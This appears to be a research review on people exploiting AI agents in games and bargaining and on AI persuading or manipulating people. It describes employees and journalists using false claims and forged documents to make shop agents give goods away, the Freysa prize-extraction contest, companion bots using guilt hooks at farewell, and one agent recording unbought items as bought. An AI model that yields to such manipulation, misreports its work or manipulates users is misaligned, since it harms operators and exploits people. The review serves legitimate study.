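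| Game | Expected a person / an AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a person / an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 79% / 83% | 75% / 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 59% / 52% | 49% / 36% |
| Chicken | 67% / 70% | 69% / 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% / 79% | 86% / 80% |

People expected about as much cooperation from an AI as from a person but cooperated less with the AI. In the Stag Hunt, where betraying a cooperative partner would have cost them money, the difference in cooperation was not significant. In a new game called Reciprocity, the partner could take a risk purely for the participant's benefit. Afterwards, 43% of participants shared the proceeds when the partner was a person, compared with 22% when it was an AI. Those who kept everything felt less guilty if the partner was an AI.

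The Trust result is by far the strongest and held up when the researchers described the AI differently. The differences in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken were significant in one-tailed tests, but two-tailed tests put both p values just above 0.05. When the researchers repeated Chicken, people cooperated with the AI more than before.

These experiments measure people's willingness to exploit an AI, and provide little evidence about whether the AI had a weakness. In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns 100 points instead of 70 if the partner cooperates, and 30 instead of 0 if the partner defects. A player therefore gains 30 points by defecting without needing to know anything about the partner. The AI also behaved as people had, so it offered the same opportunity as a human partner, but the number of people who took that opportunity differed.

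### When the AI can hit back

Repetition changes the incentive to cheat, because the partner can respond. Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, compared one-shot and finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in a laboratory, with an artificial agent that played on behalf of a human. Unlike Karpus and colleagues, they found no difference between human and artificial partners in the one-shot games. In the repeated games, people were less likely to cooperate with the artificial agent. The researchers also asked people what they expected their partner to do, and counted someone as exploiting the partner if they defected while expecting cooperation. This measure identifies attempts to take advantage, but whether an attempt benefits the player depends on how the partner responds.

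In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people each played seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Most knowingly played against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while one group played against other participants. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round, so games lasted five rounds on average. Each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 37 and the other got nothing. The researchers used one frozen version of the model and gave it no memory of earlier games, so people could learn its habits from game to game without it learning theirs.

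GPT-5.2 nearly always opened by cooperating, and its play mostly resembled tit-for-tat, which repeats the other player's last move. Against tit-for-tat, the expected totals for a game are:

- always cooperating: 5 × 30 = 150
- always defecting: 37 + 4 × 17 = 105
- defecting once and then cooperating: 37 + 0.8 × 0 + 0.64 × 150 = 133

In the last line, the person earns nothing in the second round because the AI retaliates. There is a 64% chance of reaching the third round, when cooperation resumes. Cooperating throughout is the best response.

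Without a chat window, people nevertheless cooperated in only 49% of rounds. Cooperation broke down in 64% of games, and the person defected first in almost all of those. A model of people's strategies classified 40% of them as unconditional defectors. Anwar and Georgalos link this to the exploitation that Karpus and colleagues described, but here the defectors had not found a weakness in GPT-5.2, and they were probably losing money. At eight pence a point, always defecting against tit-for-tat costs £3.60 a game, and GPT-5.2 often punished for longer than tit-for-tat would, which made defection even more costly.

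Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2025 study by Akata and colleagues, which found that GPT-4, an older model, also punished at length and tended not to forgive even a single defection. This policy is hard to exploit by cheating, but one mistake can ruin the rest of the game for both players.

Chatting with GPT-5.2 before the first round raised people's cooperation with it to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it to 85%. People who chatted with a human partner before every round cooperated 76% of the time, but by the last three games the gap between human and AI partners had shrunk to three points and was not statistically significant. The two groups that chatted with the AI took part in Lancaster, and the other two in Birmingham. A difference between the universities is unlikely to explain the 35-point effect of chatting, but it might explain some of the smaller gap between human and AI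 partners.

Chat may also have made GPT-5.2 easier to exploit, because the model seems to have carried out only about half of its threats to punish defection. Anwar and Georgalos report that speakers followed through on only half of 108 such threats, and they describe this as bluffing by participants. But when people could chat with GPT-5.2 before every round, only about 14 of the people's 849 sets of messages (1.6%) contained a threat. At least 94 of the threats must therefore have come from GPT-5.2, which puts its own rate of follow-through between 43% and 57%.

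If the model forgave each defection half the time, someone who always defected would expect 37 + 4 × (0.5 × 37 + 0.5 × 17) = 145 points, almost as much as the 150 from cooperating. At a forgiveness rate of 57%, always defecting would score slightly higher than cooperating. Nobody tested this directly, and a model might forgive less often if someone kept breaking promises. But a person could look for this kind of weakness, though most participants cooperated too steadily to find it.

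How an AI presents itself may also matter. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* tested three AI personas with 1,152 participants, who could exchange messages with an agent before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma.

In this 2024 experiment, the "fair" agents, which weighed the common interest but slightly favoured their own, overcame people's usual reluctance to cooperate with machines. Smaller studies can add little on such questions. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025), for example, had ten people play the repeated game and contradicts itself on whether people or models adapted faster.

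### People who leave before the end

Laboratory participants usually complete the experiment. Dürsch and colleagues gave 50 people €10 on arrival, and all of them stayed to play, although they could have left with the money. In online experiments, most players may drop out, and the results then describe only those who stayed.

*We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, a self-published web page, reports an extreme example from a public experiment in early 2026. In each game, one person played So Long Sucker, a four-player game of alliances and betrayal, against three language models. People won 88.4% of completed games (535 of 605), compared with the 25% expected if all four players were equally good. But visitors finished only about one in ten of the 5,746 sessions they opened.

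The page argues that losing was not why people quit. People abandoned 2,900 games after playing at least one turn, and they had already been knocked out in only 0.7% of them. However, 98% of these games ended before anyone had been knocked out, and a player can be far behind by then. The human win rate would have been 15% (535 out of 3,505) if every abandoned game had ended in a loss, and 98% if every one had ended in a win.

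Neither extreme is likely, and there is some sign of a real weakness. The models took 86% of their captures from one another, compared with the 67% expected if they chose among their three opponents at random. That would help a person who stayed out of the fighting. A record of how many pieces each player held when people quit would show much more clearly how often the person was winning.

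## People trying to talk a language model into a bad deal

Someone bargaining with a language model can type anything, so nobody can calculate a best response the way they can in the simpler games described so far. Success is also harder to define than in poker. If an AI shopkeeper grants a discount, the customer may have fooled it, or it may have made a sensible effort to keep the customer. The operator may never have specified which discounts were acceptable.

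A person can deal with a model repeatedly by sending many messages in one conversation, by starting new conversations with a model that remembers nothing, or by dealing for weeks with an agent that keeps records. Starting over helps the person because a failed attempt doesn't affect the model's later responses, and an approach that has worked before should keep working about as often. In a long conversation, the earlier messages are part of the model's input, so the model may become easier or harder to persuade even if the model itself doesn't change. An agent that keeps records might become more cautious with a customer, but it might also store a false claim and act on it later.

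### Anthropic's shopkeeper

In 2025, Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs let an AI agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices and messaged customers on Slack. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make it misbehave.

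Claudius refused to order sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances, but it was much easier to persuade to lower its prices. Employees talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, and many others used those discounts to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube.

Some of the shop's losses did not come from manipulation. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, so a customer could profit just by ordering one. This exploited a regular weakness and required no persuasion. The steepest fall in the shop's value came from buying many such cubes to sell at a loss. Claudius also failed to take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that cost $15 online, a mistake that benefited nobody. The shop's total losses are therefore a poor measure of how much it lost to manipulation.

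One employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when almost every customer was on the staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days, without anyone having found a new trick. Anthropic does not report how many people made requests or how many Claudius refused, so the success rate can't be calculated.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, for which the company and Andon Labs changed many things at once. They moved Claudius to Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, gave it customer records and showed it what each item had cost. They told it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and let it collect payment before ordering. They also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as its "CEO", partly to stop the indiscriminate discounts. The shop's weekly losses largely disappeared. After they added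 the CEO, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half.

Those two figures overstate how much firmer the shop became. The CEO also gave up revenue by tripling the number of refunds and doubling the number of store credits. It turned down more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved roughly 89% of them. Anthropic points out that the CEO and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots.

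Employees may also have asked for discounts less often. Anthropic says they had begun to tire of pressing for them and had moved on to other tricks. Without a count of requests, it is unclear how much of the drop in discounts came from a more resistant agent and how much from fewer requests.

Some of the new tricks worked. One employee convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted the same way on a name for the CEO agent. Claudius ended up announcing that another employee had been elected CEO of the business, and the project's staff had to take back control. In another case, both agents were ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, until someone told them that US law forbids it. Here they lacked knowledge more than they failed to resist persuasion, since the customer had only proposed a deal.

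### Three weeks in a newsroom

Anthropic's employees were losing interest in testing Claudius, so the company offered it to the Wall Street Journal in November 2025. Joanna Stern, a reporter at the newspaper, describes the three-week trial in an article that To Vima republished. Nearly 70 journalists could message the agent, and they had free goods to gain and little to lose from a failed attempt.

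The first version again used Sonnet 3.7. It kept to its rules while only a handful of people had access, but gradually gave way after the rest joined. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius over several hours before it agreed to give everything away for what was meant to be a single day. A colleague then used a false claim to get it to set all its prices to zero. Claudius also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then the business was more than $1,000 in the red, although the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

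After a week, the second version took over, with Sonnet 4.5 and the CEO agent. It rejected price cuts and special requests for a while. Then Long tried a different approach, supported by false documents. Both agents accepted her story, and everything was free again.

Because Long returned, this trial is closer to a repeated-interaction study than most tests of persuasion are. She had learned what kind of agent she was dealing with, changed her approach and beat a version that its developers had tried to strengthen. The trial shows that a determined person could manipulate both versions. Because each version ran only once, it doesn't show how often an attempt would succeed or how much harder the second version was to manipulate.

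It also leaves open why the agents gave way. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have lost track of its goals as instructions and conversations filled its context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. If so, persistence would matter partly because it adds text, regardless of the content. But more people in the newsroom were also trying more ideas as time went on. Clearing the agent's context and having the same people repeat their most successful attempts would be a simple way to separate these explanations. Anthropic also said the model had fewer safeguards than the versions it offers to customers, so the results may overstate how easily people could manipulate those versions.

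### A newer agent that held out

Andon Labs tested another agent, Vendo, with about 25 Fortune editors and reporters in 2026. According to *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the journalists were supposed to order conference supplies through it but immediately tried to break it. Vendo refused to buy firearms, marijuana and edible insects. It also rejected a forged letter that presented a request as officially approved.

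The original Claudius had also refused sensitive requests while giving away stock, so the refusals of firearms and drugs are not evidence of progress. The forged letter is a better comparison, since false documents had worked in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. But a single letter is a weaker test than hours of pressure from someone who kept adjusting her approach. Vendo also struggled with ordinary requests when dozens arrived together. It lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the conference.

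Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' chief executive, told Fortune that the vending machine in Anthropic's office was doing so well after six months that it had become "a bit boring". The agent could still have been easy to manipulate, because a shop can make money from cooperative customers and lose it to a few hostile ones. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, he thinks Luna, a newer agent running a full shop on Claude Sonnet 4.6, keeps better track of how much money it has. That might limit the damage from a bad deal, but it doesn't show whether people can talk Luna into one.

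### Paying to persuade Freysa

Project Vend's customers could ask as often as they liked for free, but the Freysa contest, which began in November 2024, charged for every attempt. It also had a much clearer measure of success. Its organisers put an AI agent called Freysa in charge of a pot of cryptocurrency and told it never to release the money. Anyone who persuaded it to release the money would win the pot.

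The first message to the AI bot Freysa cost $10, and the price rose 0.78% with each message, reaching about $22 by the hundredth and $100 by the three-hundredth. According to The Block's *Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans*, 195 people made 482 attempts before one of them won the prize pool of $47,316. The winner deceived Freysa rather than convincing it that it should hand over the money. The OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024) lists the payout as an incident that harmed property, although the players had paid to take part in a game that allowed it.

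The 0.2% success rate (one in 482 attempts) doesn't measure how likely a good attempt was to work. The contest stopped at the first success, so nobody sent the winning message again to see how often it would work. The players averaged only 2.5 messages each. Some may not have been trying to persuade Freysa, because if time ran out, the last person to send a message of any kind would get a larger share of the pot than the other players.

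There could also have been more than 482 serious attempts. Willison, in *0xfreysa/agent*, notes that anyone could inspect Freysa's instructions and source code. Players could study these before paying, and some may have practised on a copy. The prize gave them a reason to prepare. It was large enough that the last message, which cost about $449, was worth sending for anyone who thought it had a 1% chance of success.

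The organisers ran two more rounds with different rules, and players won both:

| Round | What players had to do | Highest message price | Prize won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act I | Get Freysa to release the money | $4,500 | $47,316 |
| Act II | Much the same as in Act I | $20 | $12,920 |
| Act III | Get Freysa to say "I love you" within five messages | $200 | $20,843 |

Act II is the best evidence that the original weakness lasted, because The Block reports that the winner used a similar method. The lower price limit also made it cheaper to keep trying. Act III hid Freysa's instructions at first and revealed them over seven days, but its task was too different to show much about whether Freysa had become better at guarding money. Public contests to make models break their safety rules also attract many attempts, but entrants succeed by getting forbidden output rather than a bad deal.

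### Bargaining in the laboratory

Experiments can fix the stakes, count every offer and compare AI with human opponents, none of which the shop trials did. However, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) point out in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* that few experiments have people bargain with a language model. Their own participants played ten rounds against either another person or an agent based on one of OpenAI's GPT models.

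In each round, two players divided 100 points. The first player made an offer. If the second rejected it, the second made a counter-offer, and if that failed too, the first made a final offer. Each delay multiplied the value of the first player's points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4. If both cared only about their own points, they could work backwards:

1. In the last stage, the first player could keep practically everything, worth 0.6² × 100 = 36.
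2. In the middle stage, the first player would therefore accept 60 points, because 0.6 × 60 = 36. That would leave the second player with 40, worth 0.4 × 40 = 16.
3. At the start, the first player can therefore offer 16 and keep 84.

People made less generous offers to the AI than to other people. They were about equally willing to accept unfair offers from either, but became more willing to accept the AI's if its earnings might go to another participant. Whoever moved first had a substantial advantage, which was larger when a person played the AI. Roles were assigned at random in every round, so the AI could have this advantage too, and the larger advantage does not mean that people exploited the AI. Fu and colleagues concluded that learning across the rounds was not the main reason for the differences between the groups.

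The game tests exploitation through play more than manipulation because it consisted of numerical offers. Chen and Huang's *Haggling with a bot* (2026), which Fu and colleagues summarise, comes closer to separating the two. People acting as retailers negotiated wholesale prices and quantities with language models acting as suppliers. The outcomes mostly resembled those between people, but the models secured higher prices when retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. Free conversation may therefore have helped people defend themselves, but it did not make the models easy to beat.

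Other studies have found model behavior that a returning customer might exploit, but didn't give anyone the chance to try. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), several small OpenAI models acting as sellers often revealed the lowest price they would accept, against their instructions. That price was $225,000, while human negotiators typically settled at $230,000. A buyer who learned to wait for the model to reveal its lowest price could save about $5,000 on each purchase without deceiving it.

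Models may also ask for too little. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people trade chips in groups of three, then gave groups of AI agents the same starting positions. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) summarises the study as finding that language models made cautious proposals that others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. Overall, people and models gained about the same. Each person played two games, with little sign of learning between them. Nobody played against a model, so it is unknown whether people could have profited from the models' caution.

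In a large competition reported in Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues' *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), people could improve their tactics, but not in live conversation. They wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with one another more than 180,000 times. Warm agents tended to do better overall, and dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. Some agents used tactics that work only against AI, so people can discover such weaknesses by writing instructions. But a person who can read each reply and change course might find different weaknesses.

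A more direct test would have the same people bargain in free text for many rounds with one model that isn't updated during the study. The model would remember earlier rounds with only some of them. Their earnings in each round would show whether they learned to get better deals, and comparing the two groups would show whether memory made the model harder to exploit.

### Persuasion without a persuader who adapts

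Automated tests can run thousands of conversations, but they don't include a person who notices what failed and tries something else. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) used one to test whether persuasion on one subject affects an AI agent's later work on another. The agent first gave its opinion on a controversial topic, such as whether to limit the risks taken by the first people sent to Mars. It then read another model's argument for the opposite view and had to commit to that view. Afterwards, it did an unrelated coding or web research task. For comparison, other agents had a neutral conversation of the same length or none at all.

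Web research took 56% longer after the persuasive conversation than after the neutral one, and the agents visited 16% more websites. Coding took about half as long. However, the agents that had no earlier conversation make these differences look less like an effect of persuasion:

| Average per task | No conversation | Neutral conversation | Persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research time | 83 seconds | 61 seconds | 96 seconds |
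| Websites visited | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Coding time | 21 seconds | 51 seconds | 25 seconds |

On all three measures, the agents that read a persuasive argument behaved more like those that had no conversation than like those that had a neutral one, so the neutral conversation seems to have changed behaviour more than the argument did. Web activity also increased whether or not the argument had changed the agent's stated opinion, and agents that were easier to persuade did not reliably show larger changes in later behaviour. The experiment is good evidence that earlier conversation can affect an unrelated task, but it only weakly supports the idea that a change of opinion is the cause.

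The study by Jeong and colleagues also differs greatly from what happened in the newsroom. It reset the agents between trials and used small models, mainly GPT-4.1 nano, with only five tasks of each type. Each agent received a single argument, and the same steps followed whatever it answered. Long won over the first version of Claudius only after more than 140 messages, so a test that stops after one argument could easily miss what a persistent person would achieve. The changes in the agents' work don't necessarily count as manipulation either, since a longer search can produce a better report.

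## Experiments in which an AI tries to influence people, once and over weeks

In some experiments, an AI tries to change what people think or do, and researchers measure how far it succeeds. This reverses the roles in the poker and haggling studies, where people look for the AI's weaknesses. A model could be very persuasive and still be easy to fool. Cicero also tried to persuade people, but only as part of playing Diplomacy, whereas these experiments were designed to measure influence.

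### Persuasion, manipulation and what researchers count

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. This includes both manipulation and rational persuasion, which relies on facts and sound reasons.

Attitude change is a shift in how people rate a statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings can also shift for other reasons, so *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) subtracts the average rating of people who had no persuasive conversation from the average rating of people a model tried to persuade. If those averages are 50 and 62, the effect is 12 points.

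A behavioural outcome is something a person does, such as donating money, signing a petition or staying in a chat. People's opinions can change without their actions changing. For example, someone may come to agree that a charity does good work and still not donate to it.

### How often a model tries and how often it succeeds

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The company's Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a policy question, one of two investment funds or one of two food supplements. About a third of the participants talked to a version with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. Another third talked to a version that also had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive anyone or make things up. The rest read information cards that favoured one side, so the experiments measure the effect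 of a conversation relative to one-sided written information.

In the policy conversations, the team used a language model to look for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one of them appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other version.

The version told to manipulate people tried to do so more than three times as often as the other version, but it was not much more successful. On policy and investments, both versions generally changed more beliefs than the cards did, and the two versions did about equally well on most measures. The version told to manipulate was better at strengthening people's existing investment preferences and at reversing their choice of supplement. The other version was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference for a supplement. Results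 in India usually differed from those in the UK and the US, so a test in one country does not reliably predict results in another.

Actions changed less than beliefs. After talking to the model, people were more likely to put bonus money into the investment strategy they had chosen. In the policy and supplement experiments, people's beliefs shifted, but whether they gave up part of their bonus did not change significantly.

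People moved towards the model's view more often in conversations where the model maligned others or made the person doubt their surroundings, and less often where it appealed to fear or guilt. These correlations are hard to interpret, because the model may have appealed to fear when a person was already resisting. Comparing the two versions gives better evidence, since people were randomly assigned to one or the other. The comparison suggests that the extra manipulation usually had little additional effect.

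### Expert persuaders who practised

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with people who are good at persuasion. The researchers ran four experiments and published their plans for each in advance. AI and human persuaders held 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was an AI or a person. Three of the experiments concerned British policy questions, and the control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

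AI moved opinions by roughly 13 to 14 points more than the neutral chat did. Every group of human persuaders did less well:

| Human persuaders | Live practice for the study | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | None, but typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours | 7.2 |
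| Elite debaters | 1.5 hours | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 7 hours in total | 9.7 |

These groups differ in many ways besides practice, so only the last two rows show whether people improved. Forty-three of the 56 debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They also competed for bonuses of up to £1,000.

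Coaching led the debaters to make 54% more checkable claims per conversation than before. In a direct comparison, their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, but the gain was not statistically significant (95% range from −0.5 to 2.5). The AI's lead over them shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1, though about half of the drop came from the AI doing slightly worse in the second experiment.

The AI's lead seems to come from how much it writes. It answered almost at once with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

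Persuading people with factual claims is rational persuasion only if the claims are true. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate. A conversation full of factual claims can therefore persuade people partly by misinforming them, and their opinion ratings won't show whether it did.

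In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the researchers asked participants for their opinions again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. People from the fundraising experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

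### Whether later conversations add to the first

An effect that fades this much would matter more if later conversations renewed or added to it. Many of Hackenburg and colleagues' participants took part several times, but within each experiment they discussed a different issue each time, so the results cannot show the effect of repeated conversations about the same issue.

Simple arithmetic can't fill the gap. Suppose every conversation adds 12.9 points and the same share of the total fades each month. For 1.9 points to remain after ten months, about 82.6% must survive each month. With one conversation a month, the effect would climb towards

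$$\frac{12.9}{1-0.826}\approx 74\ \text{points}.$$

Hardly anyone has that much room to move on a 100-point scale. Either later conversations add less than the first, or most of the fading happens early, or both. Finding out which would require an experiment with repeated conversations.

Repetition might help a persuader by building trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a series of trials in which AI persuaders won people's agreement 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human persuaders. When people began by disagreeing, AI and human persuaders combined succeeded in 69% of first trials, before anyone knew their record, and in 70% of final trials after a helpful record. AI persuaders with a mixed record did worse than those with a helpful one. These results fit the idea that people start out trusting, so a persuader's record can lower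 their trust more than it can raise it.

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults each had four weekly ten-turn conversations with one of four language models. Each person kept the same model throughout and discussed the same topic, either climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. The website encouraged people to challenge the model, and the model had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in their arguments and never let them change the subject.

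After each conversation, people rated how convinced they still were of their initial arguments, how much the conversation had changed their opinion and how human it had felt. They also said how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep rather than give to a related charity.

*Talk2AI* presents the data for others to analyse and does not report whether opinions or trust rose or fell over the four weeks. The data should be more useful for studying trust than opinion. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire before every conversation, including the first, which provides a baseline. They answered the opinion and donation questions only after each conversation, so there are no earlier answers against which to measure the first conversation's effect. The question about opinion change also doesn't record the direction of the change.

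Any trend in these answers would also be hard to attribute to the AI, because no group answered the same questions without talking to one. Of the 2,644 people who registered, the final data include only the 770 who completed everything and passed the quality checks, and they may have been unusually interested or agreeable.

### Four weeks with a warmer or colder model

The most informative multi-week experiment varied the model's manner instead of its arguments. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 UK adults talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about 89% of them finished.

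The researchers controlled the model's warmth with a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to a trait. In simplified form, they replaced the model's internal state $h$ with

$$h+\lambda v,$$

where $v$ is the vector for seeking a relationship and $\lambda$ is the dose. At $\lambda=1$ the model joked, expressed emotions, claimed personal experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. At $\lambda=-1$ it was cold and formal. People met one of five doses at random. The researchers estimate that a typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as a dose of 0.28.

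Here is how the warmer versions ($\lambda$ above zero) compared with the colder ones (below zero), and what happened over the month. Apart from health, people gave all ratings on 100-point scales:

| What people reported | Warmer versions compared with colder | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 11 points higher in the first session | Lead down to 4 points by the twentieth session |
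| How helpful it was | No significant difference | The comparison stayed the same |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 points higher on average | Fell for everyone, and faster with warmer versions |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher on average | Rose for everyone, and faster with warmer versions |
| Seeing the model as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 points higher on average | No significant change after the first week |
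| Emotional and social health | No detectable difference at the end | – |

The effects changed over time in different ways. The appeal of a warm model wore off, partly because people tired of it and partly because they came to like the colder versions more. People quickly came to see the model as a friend, and this perception then levelled off. They became sadder about parting from it, even though they felt less understood.

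Kirk and colleagues interpret this as people coming to want the model more while liking it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction. But sadness rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose access, so it may have been a reaction to that loss, with little attachment building up before then.

The researchers also sorted participants by their individual trends and found that 23.0% came to want the model more while liking it less. That figure alone is not alarming, because wanting rose in about 68% of people and liking fell in about 41%, so 28% would show both if the two trends were unrelated. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative, with about one more person showing the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warmer version instead of a colder one.

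Engagement, attachment and the desire for future AI companionship all peaked at a moderate dose of warmth, about 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off.

The topic of conversation also affected how much people relied on the model. Half of the participants talked about emotional and personal matters, and the others about British policy. Those in the emotional conversations relied on the model more, by acting on its advice or wanting to bring it their problems. The gap between the groups grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, which is the result in the trial that comes closest to showing trust building up over time. The emotional health of people in the emotional conversations ended slightly worse than that of people who had discussed policy.

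Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations had little effect. People noticed the memory, rating it at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for the model without it. But it did not significantly change how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the model, or their health at the end. They saw the model as slightly more of a friend (3.0 points) and AI as more conscious (4.5 points). Kirk and colleagues suggest that warmth can create an illusion of memory, because the warmer versions seemed more personalised even to people whose model had no memory.

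A separate group of 1,506 people had just one conversation and answered the closing questions a month later. A warmer model had no significant effect on their wish for AI companionship, but it raised that wish by 5.8 points among people who talked to the model all month. Belief that AI really is conscious likewise rose by 4.9 points after a month of conversations but did not rise significantly after just one conversation.

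The difference in results may not be due to the number of conversations, because the groups also differed in how recent the last one was. People in the daily trial had just been talking to the model, while the others had had a month to forget their conversation. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to one conversation or many.

The trial's main results stop at four weeks, so they do not show how long the attachment lasted, which longer studies can examine. *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026) describes a six-month randomised trial of AI agents that encouraged physical activity. The researchers chose that length because curiosity about new health technology fades quickly, and they added a follow-up phase because some persuasive techniques backfire after they stop being used. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion app Character.AI for about a year,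 but these users chose how much to use it.

### One sentence at the moment of leaving

A model may not need weeks to affect what people do. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play a user and say goodbye 200 times in each of six popular companion apps. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the responses used guilt, a hint of something still to come, or another manipulative tactic, while the sixth, a wellness app, never used any.

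In one of the researchers' experiments, 1,160 Americans chatted with a companion bot for 5 or 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The bot replied with a neutral goodbye or with "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who received the second reply stayed longer, sent more messages and wrote more words.

The length of the earlier chat made no significant difference, so this kind of hook evidently doesn't depend on a relationship. But ten extra minutes with an unfamiliar AI is a weak test of what a relationship adds, and De Freitas and colleagues accept that a much longer or closer relationship could strengthen other tactics, especially those that rely on guilt.

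In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people who got a neutral goodbye after 15 minutes of chat stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. Those who got the hook stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Four other tactics, including pretending to grab the user by the arm, also worked, though less well.

This is closer to a test of manipulation than most persuasion experiments are, because the bot gave people no real reason to stay. The hook made them more curious but didn't make them expect to enjoy the conversation more. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative farewell and found that 75.4% of the users had repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite. Still, the outcome is only about a minute of extra chat, and it would take a study of regular users to show whether the extra time accumulates.

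### An algorithm that learned to steer choices

The program that beat KataGo practised on copies of its target. Nobody can copy a person, so Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a substitute. Their method has four steps:

1. Record how people behave in a task under ordinary conditions.
2. Train a small neural network, the "learner model", to predict each person's next choice from what that person has done and seen so far.
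3. Freeze the learner model and train a second program, the "adversary", against it by trial and error. The adversary decides what the simulated person sees or earns next, and it scores whenever this produces the behaviour the researchers want.
4. Test the adversary on new people. The learner model follows each person's choices and passes the adversary a running summary, which the adversary uses to decide its next move.

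In the second step, training makes the following total as small as possible:

$$L=-\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log \pi^{n}_{t}(a^{n}_{t})$$

Here $a^n_t$ is what person $n$ chose on trial $t$, and $\pi^n_t(a^n_t)$ is the probability the model had given to that choice. A choice the model gave 80% adds 0.22 to the total, while one it gave 20% adds 1.61. The model therefore improves by giving high probabilities to the choices people make.

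In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares. After each choice, they saw a smiling face worth one cent or a sad face worth nothing. The adversary tried to make them prefer one square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each and decide before each choice which squares would carry a reward.

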